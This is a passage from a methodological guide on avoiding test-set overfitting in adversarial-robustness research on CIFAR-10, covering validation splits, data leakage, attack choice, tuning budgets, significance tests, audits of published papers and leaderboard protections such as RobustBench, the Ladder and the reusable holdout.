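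Filtering generated images can also leak information about the held-out data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* generated 5 million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. If that classifier was trained on the held-out images, the selection will carry a little information about them. The later certification study chose its million images at random to avoid bias from the classifier.

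Which score a leak spoils depends on whose copies get into training:

| Leak | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Twins of held-out images among the other training images | Slightly too high | Honest |
| Twins of test images in the official training set | Honest | Slightly too high |
| Tiny Images copies of held-out images | Too high | Honest |
| Tiny Images copies of test images | Honest | Too high |
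| Generator trained on all 50,000 training images | Possibly too high | Honest |
| Generator checkpoint chosen on the test images | Honest | Possibly too high |
| Settings copied from a paper that tuned on the test images | Honest | Possibly too high |

Data leakage that affects the validation score can lead researchers to choose a poor model, usually one that memorises more. If the leakage affects the test score, the error becomes part of the published result.

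Comparing the validation and test scores at the end can reveal a large leak. With 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images, the two scores of a model with 50% robust accuracy should be within about 1.7 points of each other 95% of the time. A much larger gap suggests that the training data contains copies of images from the higher-scoring set.

The hypothetical study uses no extra or generated images, so the researcher only needs to check whether held-out images have near-duplicates in the training set. The researcher finds 120 that do, returns them to the training set, and replaces them with images from the same classes that have no near-duplicates.

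### 3. Choose the validation score and the attack

PGD-10 is fast enough to run on the held-out images after every epoch. Researchers can then rank checkpoints by robust accuracy or by the average loss on the attacked images, and the two rankings sometimes differ.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared such criteria in ordinary training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, chose a checkpoint from each run with several validation criteria, and measured the shortfall

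$$\Delta = \frac{m^{\star} - m}{m^{\star}},$$

where $m$ is the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint and $m^{\star}$ is the best test accuracy of any checkpoint in the run. They used $m^{\star}$ only for this comparison. For networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy gave a shortfall of 18.3% at the 95th percentile, so this describes the bad cases. Choosing the one with the highest validation accuracy gave 1.8%. A likely reason is that a few confidently wrong answers can raise the average loss while accuracy is still improving.

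No criterion was best in every setting, and accuracy was less reliable when it was also used to decide when to stop training. When training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, accuracy's shortfall rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. The shortfall rose from 5.1% to 14.0% for networks trained with a different loss, called C-Loss, and from 10.4% to 19.8% on 26 tabular datasets with cross-entropy training.

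Apicella and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, but a stopping rule like this probably works worse there. Robust accuracy can stay nearly flat for thirty epochs before the learning rate drops, as it did in the log from Rice and colleagues, so a rule that stops training after 20 flat epochs could end the run before the big improvement that follows the drop. It is safer to finish the planned schedule, save the checkpoints, and choose the one with the highest robust accuracy.

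PGD and AutoAttack can rank close settings differently, and for some methods they give very different accuracies. Brooks and colleagues trained networks with several losses designed to move the decision boundary away from the images. One network had 49.26% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.13% under AutoAttack. A network trained with DyART, another method, had 33.52% and 33.24% under the same attacks. Anyone who ranked the methods by Auto-PGD alone would have chosen a network with almost no robustness.

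The researcher therefore needs to test the finalists with a stronger attack, still on the held-out images. Running AutoAttack on two or three models per method takes a manageable amount of compute. For models adversarially trained with PGD, accuracy is normally three or four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. A drop of ten points or more suggests that PGD isn't working properly on that model, and the researcher should find out why before using PGD to compare any more settings.

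In the example, the researcher chooses checkpoints and ranks settings by PGD-10, then runs AutoAttack on the top three settings for each method.

### 4. Give every method the same search budget

Held-out images can't correct for a poorly tuned baseline, so the researcher should decide how many training runs each method gets, including pilot runs, before starting.

Carmon and colleagues found that their baseline's robust accuracy depended on its training settings. When they trained it with the settings of their own method, it overfitted and reached 50.8%. With early stopping and the settings published for TRADES, it reached 54.1%. Using the first figure would have added 3.3 points to the apparent benefit of their extra images. Uesato and colleagues improved plain adversarial training by about 3 points over an earlier implementation, mainly by using a shorter learning-rate schedule.

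Wong and Kolter tuned the learning-rate schedule for a baseline on held-out images, then used the same schedule for all the other methods. This is a cautious option for researchers who can't run a full search for every method. It probably favours the baseline, so a win for the new method is more convincing.

Holding out data doesn't guarantee that every method gets the same amount of tuning. Brooks and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for one loss. For DyART, which takes much longer to train, they ran 15 short trials, trained the ten best in full, and copied the settings specific to its loss from the original paper. This difference in tuning is far too small to explain the 33-point gap under AutoAttack, but it might have explained a one-point gap.

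Training against a weak attack can reduce the compute needed to search for settings. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) tested whether the results can predict which settings will work with a strong attack. Its experiments trained networks on three datasets with one, five, ten and twenty attack steps, covering 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU hours. Errors after training with five or ten steps had a correlation of at least 80%, and usually over 90%, with errors after training with twenty. One-step training was less reliable, with correlations as low as 53%.

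They then let a search program choose the number of attack steps and epochs for each trial, so that it could test many settings with little compute and do full runs only for the promising ones. On CIFAR-10, the program took 22 hours to find a setting as good as the one the best alternative found in 32. That is a saving of 31%, although the paper reports about 40%. The largest speed-up was 2.1 times, on the house-number dataset SVHN.

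The CIFAR-10 experiment used a small network and at most 16 epochs, so it provides little evidence about robust overfitting late in training. This matters for weight decay because low values look better early in training, so a search with very short runs could select the wrong value. Using fewer attack steps is probably safer than shortening the runs, provided that every method gets the same reduction.

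Mendes and colleagues also show how quickly a search can grow. They trained many of their networks normally before training them adversarially. Allowing different learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes in the two phases increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560 and reduced the lowest adversarial error by a relative average of about 5%. A new method with an extra phase should not get eight times as many runs as its baseline.

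In the invented study, each method gets nine runs. Crop-and-flip has no patch length to tune, so the researcher combines three weight decays with three learning rates. Each run takes 18 hours, a realistic figure for a ResNet-18 with ten attack steps, so the 18 runs take 324 hours. Using five steps would reduce this to about 180 hours, because each update would need six passes through the network instead of eleven.

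These are the CutMix scores under PGD-10 on the 5,000 held-out images:

| Weight decay | Patch of 8 pixels | Patch of 16 pixels | Patch of 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 51.32% | 51.98% | 50.84% |
| 0.0005 | 53.40% | 53.62% | 53.76% |
| 0.001 | 53.18% | 53.70% | 52.66% |

If the best score is at the edge of the grid, the range may be too narrow. Here the highest score is at the largest patch, but in the other two rows that patch scores worst, so the researcher leaves the grid as it is. Extending it would also have required extra runs for crop-and-flip.

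### 5. Choose a setting and decide whether to retrain

The three finalists score as follows under AutoAttack on the held-out images:

| Weight decay | Patch | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 24 pixels | 53.76% | 49.64% |
| 0.001 | 16 pixels | 53.70% | 49.88% |
| 0.0005 | 16 pixels | 53.62% | 50.12% |

The researcher chooses the last one, following a rule written down before the search. The differences are about the size of their standard error, so the choice is nearly arbitrary. Using the test set to break the tie would be test-set selection, and a wrong choice probably lowers accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. Crop-and-flip does best with the middle values, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1.

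The researcher can now keep training on 45,000 images or return the held-out images and retrain on all 50,000, and neither choice biases the test score. Retraining makes sense for a leaderboard entry, because most competing entries were trained on the full set. It is less useful for comparing two methods, because both lose the same images.

Retraining leaves no held-out images for choosing a checkpoint. There are a few ways around this:

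- Reuse the stopping point. If the validation runs peaked four epochs after the learning rate dropped, stop the new run four epochs after its drop. With a batch size of 128, an epoch now has 391 updates instead of 352, which should matter little.
- Use a schedule that ends near the peak. Wong and Kolter used a learning rate that rose and then fell over 100 epochs. They checked every method on held-out images, and the last checkpoint won each time.
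- Train on enough extra data. Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training without their 500,000 extra images, but not with them.

The evidence for the last two is thin. Wong and Kolter trained against corruptions such as blur and fog, not changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and Carmon and colleagues used only one recipe. A researcher who relies on either should first confirm on a validation run that the last checkpoint is about as good as the best. The retrained model's robust accuracy on the training images should also end up close to its value at the chosen checkpoint of the validation run. If it is much higher, the new run has probably gone on too long.

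The researcher in the example only wants to compare CutMix with crop-and-flip, and so doesn't retrain on all 50,000.

### 6. Repeat with new seeds

The winning run may have had a lucky seed as well as a good setting. Rerunning the setting with new seeds removes that luck, as long as the researcher averages all the new runs instead of picking the best. The baseline needs the same number of new runs.

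Training a large model several times is expensive, but even record-setting groups can repeat some runs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports five training runs of one of its smaller Wide ResNets, each lasting 400 epochs. A group that can afford only one run of its largest model can at least report the spread in results for a smaller one.

If the winning search run scores higher on the held-out images than every new run, its score was probably lucky. The setting may still be good, but the average of the new runs is a better estimate of its performance. If scores vary much more for one method than for the other, it is worth checking whether some runs failed partway through.

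The researcher trains five new networks per method and chooses each checkpoint using the held-out images. The new CutMix networks score between 53.2% and 53.8% under PGD-10, so the search run's 53.62% was not unusual.

### 7. Run AutoAttack on the test set once

Before using the test set, the researcher writes down which ten checkpoints to test and which version of AutoAttack to use. The researcher then evaluates each checkpoint once on all 10,000 test images and reports every result in the paper.

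A researcher who finds a bug after the test evaluation, such as a mistake in how the program rescales the pixels, can fix it and repeat the evaluation if they disclose this in the paper. Returning to the grid because the score was disappointing is different, since the next setting would then depend on the test images. A researcher who does this anyway should report both scores and their order.

The rule applies to the defence but not to the attack. Let $R(f)$ be the true robust accuracy of classifier $f$ on the test images, and let $R_a(f)$ be its accuracy under attack $a$. Every attack gives an upper bound, so

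$$R(f) \leq \min_a R_a(f) \leq R_a(f).$$

Trying more attacks on the test images and keeping the lowest result can lower the measured score toward $R(f)$ but never below it. There is no such limit when trying more classifiers and keeping the highest result, because this partly selects for luck.

Carmon and colleagues tuned PGD against their own model. Changing the step size and the number of steps and random restarts lowered the model's robust accuracy from 63.4% to 62.3%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 59.53%, so even a tuned attack of one kind can miss many adversarial examples.

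Floris, Mura and colleagues found much larger effects in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their attack searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier, and they tuned it for each of nine RobustBench models. With one combination of optimiser and step-size schedule, average robust accuracy was 96% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 64% when it used the difference between class scores. AutoAttack's average for the same models was also 64%.

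The attack was tuned on 100 test images and evaluated on 1,000 others. This separation is needed to support a claim that the attack will work well on new images with the same settings, though not to get a valid upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

Every model in a comparison also has to be attacked equally thoroughly. If a researcher spends a week tuning an attack against a rival's model and runs only the default against their own, both scores are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the rival's is tighter and the ranking is unfair. Carmon and colleagues erred in the safer direction by tuning the attack to lower their own model's accuracy as much as possible and then using it on other people's models.

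### The result of the invented study

The five CutMix networks score 49.21%, 49.47%, 49.30%, 49.62% and 49.25% under AutoAttack, an average of 49.37%. The crop-and-flip networks average 48.12%. The winning CutMix run had scored 50.12% on the held-out images, close enough to the test average that there is no sign of a leak.

The 95% interval for CutMix is roughly 48.4% to 50.3%. Averaging over five seeds hardly narrows it, because all the networks are tested on the same images. The interval for CutMix's 1.25-point lead over crop-and-flip is much narrower. To compute it, the researcher takes each test image and subtracts the share of crop-and-flip networks that classified it correctly from the share of CutMix networks that did. If these 10,000 differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, the standard error of their average is 0.22 percentage points, and the interval is about 0.8 to 1.7 points.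 Adding the spread between seeds as a separate source of error barely changes this interval.

Now suppose another researcher had started with the same 18 search runs but tested all of them on the test set and reported the highest scores. The last row of the table adds a common shortcut, which is to tune only the new method and run the baseline with a weight decay of 0.0002 copied from older code:

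| How the researcher chose | CutMix | Crop-and-flip | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, then five new seeds | 49.37% | 48.12% | 1.25 |
| Best test score for both methods | 49.71% | 48.35% | 1.36 |
| Best test score for CutMix, copied settings for the baseline | 49.71% | 46.20% | 3.51 |

Choosing the setting on the test set adds 0.34 points to the CutMix score but only 0.11 to the lead, because it raises the baseline's score too. It also leads to a different setting, with a weight decay of 0.001. Leaving the baseline untuned distorts the comparison far more, nearly tripling the lead. The usual interval around 49.71% would be just as wide as the interval for a score chosen on held-out data, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the score was the best of nine.

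## Checking a published score and protecting a shared leaderboard

A reader has to work out from a paper's text, code and tables whether the researchers used the test images to choose the score they published. Leaderboard organisers face the same problem with every entry, but they can also limit what researchers learn from the test images.

### What to look for in a paper and its code

The size of the training set is a good first clue to whether researchers used the test set to make choices. If they train on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and report the "best" checkpoint of each run, they almost certainly chose it using the test images, because no other official images are left. Training on 45,000 or 49,000 images suggests a validation split, though the researchers may have used it for only some of their choices. Useful words to search for are "best", "select", "tuned" and "early stopping".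 The appendix is worth reading closely, especially the captions of plots that compare settings.

The word "validation" doesn't settle the matter. ImageNet has an official validation set on which nearly everyone reports results, and some people use the same name for CIFAR-10's test images. In code, the thing to check is where the images come from. With the common PyTorch tools, `train=False` loads the official test images, whatever the program calls them afterwards:

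```
val_set = CIFAR10(root, train=False)

if val_robust_acc > best_acc:
    best_acc = val_robust_acc
    save(model, "best.pt")
```

A program with these lines picks its checkpoint on the test set.

The main question about the baseline is whether the researchers tuned it themselves or copied its settings from older code. Readers can do a quick check by looking up the same method and network on RobustBench. If the paper's baseline is clearly worse than the published model, part of the reported gain probably comes from the weak baseline.

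A reader can count the combinations of settings tried by multiplying the number of values for each setting. Four batch sizes, three learning rates and three weight decays make 36 combinations. This count is a minimum, since people seldom report their pilot runs. A "±" after a score usually describes the spread between seeds, which doesn't include the chance effect of which images are in the test set.

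### Comparing two models on the same images

The last check is whether the lead is larger than the noise. Two models in a comparison usually face the same test images, and the images that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these $b + c$ images is like the toss of a fair coin, and

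$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. ("Right" here means that the model still gives the correct label after AutoAttack has done its worst to that particular model. The attacked images differ between the models, but the originals are the same.)

Take the 2023 record of 71.07% and the 70.69% that it beat. The totals below are real, but the split assumes that the models disagree on 1,000 images:

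| | 70.69% model right | 70.69% model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 71.07% model right | 6,588 | 519 |
| 71.07% model wrong | 481 | 2,412 |

This gives $z = 38/\sqrt{1000} = 1.20$. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much 23% of the time. The standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, half what it would be if the models had been tested on separate sets of images. For the lead to be significant at the usual 5% level, the models would have to disagree on fewer than about 376 images. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can count the actual disagreements, because Croce and colleagues offer both models for download.

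With 1,000 disagreements, a lead has to be about 0.62 points to be significant. In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, 41 of the 49 gaps between neighbours in the CIFAR-10 top 50 were smaller than that. The models ranked 54 to 57, three Wide ResNets and a transformer, were within 0.15 points (15 images) of each other, so their order probably means nothing.

McNemar's test assumes that nobody picked either model by its score on these images. If a researcher picked one of the models from 20 settings fixed in advance, multiplying the probability by 20 is a simple, cautious correction. The probability of a lead of at least 100 images arising by luck, given 1,000 disagreements, is 0.0016. The correction raises it to 0.03, which is still significant. The test compares two trained networks, not two methods, so it can't correct for a lucky seed or a badly tuned baseline.

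### Four published studies

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) report that they trained each network for 200 epochs and, where they stopped early, chose to "select the best model based on test PGD-10 accuracy". They were studying a fast form of adversarial training that attacks each image with one step from a random starting point, and they left out the usual step of clipping the change back to the budget. Robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, with a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points for each.

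Choosing a checkpoint on the test set can't explain a gain of four points. Even if all 200 checkpoints were equally good and made independent errors, the best would score only about 1.4 points above its true accuracy. The baseline presumably had the same advantage.

The baseline is a bigger worry. RobustBench lists the original model for this fast method, which uses the same type of network, at 43.21% under AutoAttack. Under PGD, a weaker attack, that model would probably reach about 46%. If so, the 43.57% in the 2021 study comes from a weak version of the baseline, and the real gain may be closer to one or two points than to four. The long schedule could explain the weak baseline, since this kind of training can collapse before the learning rate drops.

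Brooks and colleagues did hold out 5,000 images, and they describe choosing the models with the best validation scores from each search. But in the caption of their results table, they describe the same models as having the highest clean accuracy and "the highest APGD accuracy on the test set". (APGD is Auto-PGD.) One pair of rows in that table, for the simplest of their margin-based losses, helps to settle which description is right:

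| Model | Clean accuracy, validation | Clean accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| "Best clean accuracy" | 88.64% | 87.62% |
| "Best APGD accuracy" | 88.70% | 87.35% |

If they had chosen models using validation images, the model in the lower row would have been best on clean accuracy as well. So they seem to have used the test images, unless the table contains a mistake. The pairs for the other methods fit either description. This doesn't affect the 33-point gap they found under AutoAttack, but it does mean that a paper with a proper validation split can still contain test-tuned scores.

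Wang added a distance-based final layer to existing robust models and saved computation by attacking "only 25% of the test samples". Wang chose these 2,500 images at random and used the same ones for every model. A robust accuracy of 74% measured on them has a standard error of 0.88 points, and the four gains on CIFAR-10 were 1.6, 2.2, 2.3 and 5.6 points.

The paired comparison supports the gains more strongly than an unpaired one, which puts the smallest gain at less than two standard errors. If each model and its modified version disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, so the smallest gain is 2.5 standard errors and the others are at least 3.5. The quarter doesn't seem to be an unusual sample. The four original models scored between 0.0 and 0.6 points above their leaderboard results, and Wang expected a difference of about half a point because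 the attack used 40 steps instead of 100.

The comparison has weaknesses that more test images wouldn't fix. Wang fine-tuned the new layer for one epoch but compared the result with the original models as downloaded. A fairer baseline would be the original final layer after the same fine-tuning. In a related control on ImageNet, a version with an ordinary final layer lost 3.0 points, so fine-tuning alone may not explain the gains. Wang also lists the learning rate and other settings without saying which images guided the choice. The caption of the first figure mentions a CIFAR-10 "validation set", but the paper describes only training and test images, so this is probably the test set.

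The fourth case is the 73.71% record. Bartoldson and colleagues took most of their settings from the previous record holders, including the weight decay, label smoothing and attack steps. They searched for the batch size and learning rate themselves, using preliminary models trained on different amounts of data. They used test images to guide this search. In an appendix caption, they write that they chose "settings with higher test accuracy after a PGD attack", and the plot is labelled `CW_test_acc`.

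The search behind the record used the test images, but the effect is probably small. The researchers chose only two batch sizes and three learning rates, which they assigned by the size of the training set. They then trained the record network from scratch, and much of the luck in a preliminary model's score doesn't carry over to a different network. Even picking the best of twenty equally good settings would add only about 0.4 points. The record is 2.64 points above the 71.07% model, so $z$ for the difference is about 8 if the two models disagree on 1,000 images.

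### What RobustBench checks

Croce and colleagues require a public paper and the model's weights for every RobustBench entry, though researchers can share the weights privately. They temporarily accept an entry without weights if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

To submit a model, researchers fill in a form on the project's code page. Croce and colleagues ask them to run the benchmark on all 10,000 test images first, which produces a small results file. The file has twelve fields, including the architecture, the budget, the accuracy reported in the paper and whether the training used additional data. Neither the file nor the public leaderboard has a field for validation images, the number of settings tried or the number of seeds.

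The organisers have put much more work into catching weak attacks. They invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and they rank each model by its "best known" robust accuracy. MeanSparse has already lost first place this way, after an attack that used a smooth substitute for the model's flat operation when computing gradients lowered its score from 75.28% to 73.10%. The network that MeanSparse modifies scores 73.71%, so the modification seems to have made it slightly less robust. The unmodified network is first on RobustBench again, although MeanSparse still has the highest AutoAttack score. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the network it was built on.

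Exposing a lucky choice of settings takes new images, or some control over what researchers learn from the old ones.

An easy first step would be to add a field to the results file for which images guided the choice of checkpoint and settings, with "test images" as an acceptable answer. The organisers couldn't verify the answer, but readers could at least compare models that were selected the same way, just as the field for additional data lets them compare models trained with or without it. RobustBench could also publish a standard list of 5,000 training images to hold out. It could also list the test images each model still classifies correctly under attack, so that readers could run McNemar's test without repeating AutoAttack.

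### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning contests with a secret test set. The organisers choose a step size, for example one percentage point, and display only the best score so far. When a new model arrives, they do the following:

1. Compute its score on the secret test set.
2. Compare it with the displayed score plus the step.
3. If the new score is higher, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and display it.
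4. Otherwise, leave the displayed score alone and tell the entrant nothing more.

Here is what would have happened to the best-known CIFAR-10 models trained with extra or generated images, using a one-point step:

| Year | Real score | Score to beat | Displayed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 1% | 60% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 61% | 66% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 67% | 66% |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 67% | 71% |
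| 2023 | 71.07% | 72% | 71% |
| 2024 (smaller network) | 71.59% | 72% | 71% |
| 2024 (record network) | 73.71% | 72% | 74% |

Three of the seven models wouldn't have changed what the leaderboard displayed. Their developers would have learned only that the models hadn't met the threshold, so they couldn't have used the exact scores to tune their next attempt.

The Ladder is particularly good at stopping people from extracting labels. The vote among random guessers that Hardt and Recht describe requires knowing which of the 1,000 classifiers scored above 50%. With a one-point step, the displayed score would start at about 50%, probably rise once when a lucky guesser passed 51%, and then stop changing, because a score above 52% would be more than four standard errors above chance. The cheat would identify only one or two classifiers that scored above 50%, instead of about 500, and a vote among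 so few gains almost nothing.

The worst-case guarantee improves because the displayed score can rise only a limited number of times, which removes most branches from the tree of possible models. For 1,000 adaptive entries and 10,000 images, by Blum and Hardt's bound, the displayed score is within about 27 points of the best model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Without the Ladder, the limit was 68 points. A step of about five points gives the tightest bound, 16 points, but would have hidden the 2024 record.

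Blum and Hardt also describe a version with no fixed step, in which a new model has to beat the current best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. With 1,000 disagreements, one standard error is 0.32 points, so the 71.07% model would have passed with its 0.38-point lead. This threshold is low enough that models no better than the current best will sometimes pass.

### The reusable holdout

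In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a different method, usually called the reusable holdout. The organisers compare a model's score on images that researchers may use freely with its score on hidden images. If the gap is within a threshold, they report the visible score, which the researcher already knows. If it is larger, they report the hidden score with random noise added. They also add noise to the threshold.

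In this invented run, the threshold is two points before the noise:

| Model | Visible score | Hidden score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.4% | 52.0% | 0.4 | 2.3 | 52.4% |
| B | 53.3% | 52.1% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 53.3% |
| C | 55.1% | 52.2% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 51.9% |
| D | 52.9% | 53.0% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 52.9% |

Model C has overfitted the visible images, which the researcher learns from a reported score 0.3 points below the true hidden score. For the other three models, the researcher learns only that their visible and hidden scores roughly agree. The organisers limit the number of answers like the one about C, perhaps to 20, and retire the hidden images when that limit is reached.

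With the noise added, changing any one hidden image would barely change the probability of each answer. The answers therefore reveal little about particular images, even to someone who designs each model around the previous answers. For a given accuracy, the number of adaptive questions that organisers can safely answer from $n$ images grows roughly with $n^2$ if they add suitable noise, and with $n$ if they don't.

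The reusable holdout suits a researcher who wants a warning about overfitting, but it makes a poor leaderboard. In the example, D is the best model on the hidden images, yet the holdout returns a higher score for B. The threshold hides differences of less than about a point, which are the ones in dispute on CIFAR-10. For adversarial training, the visible images also have to be validation images, because robust accuracy late in a run can be 16 points higher on the training images than on the test images. A comparison with training images would therefore exceed the threshold nearly every time and use up the budget.

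### Hidden images, submission limits and new test sets

Neither method can protect CIFAR-10's existing test set, because its images and labels have been public since 2009 and researchers can compute exact scores themselves as often as they like. Submission limits don't help either, because nearly all of the selection happens before anyone submits a model. RobustBench has fewer than 100 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget.

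A protected leaderboard would therefore need new images. The organisers would have to keep both the images and their labels secret, since anyone can look at a picture of a frog and label it.

Keeping test labels private is harder for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. To measure accuracy, organisers can let entrants download unlabelled images and send back predictions. A white-box attack uses the model's own gradients, so whoever runs it must have the model, the images and the labels. The organisers would therefore need the weights of every entry and would have to run the attacks themselves. RobustBench already does this with the public images, so the extra burden is mostly computing time.

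Outside attackers are the bigger problem. The attack that broke MeanSparse came from someone who could study both the model and the test images. If the images were hidden, outsiders could develop an attack on the old test set and send the program to the organisers, who would run it and return only the final score. The organisers would have to make sure the program couldn't copy the images. The 2017 CIFAR-10 challenge avoided this difficulty by publishing the images and at first keeping the model secret.

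The new set would also have to be large. If two models disagree on 10% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.71 points with 2,000 images (the size of CIFAR-10.1), and reducing that to 0.25 points takes 16,000 images. Tiny Images is no longer available as a source, and pictures from anywhere else would probably be easier or harder than the originals. That difference in difficulty would matter less for a ranking, because Croce and colleagues could run all 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for this budget in their library on the new images and start with a full table of comparable scores. Generated pictures would be easy to produce, but all of the top ten models depend on training with generated pictures, and a test set made the same way might favour them.

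Replacing the hidden images regularly would solve several of these problems. The organisers could use a set of 16,000 images for a year and then publish it. Outsiders could then attack the models on it freely, and any leak would do damage for only a year. If 50 equally good models with 70% robust accuracy competed on one set, and the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the winner's score would be about 0.4 points too high. Testing the same model on the next year's images would remove that inflation. However, the organisers would have to collect and check thousands of labelled images every year, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer project.

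The Ladder and the reusable holdout would add little with hidden images and so few entries. They are more useful for contests that receive thousands of automated submissions. Limiting each group to a few submissions a year would be simpler, and the organisers could publish exact scores, which readers need to judge small differences. The organisers should keep the results for individual images secret until they retire the set, because those results would show entrants which images their model gets wrong.
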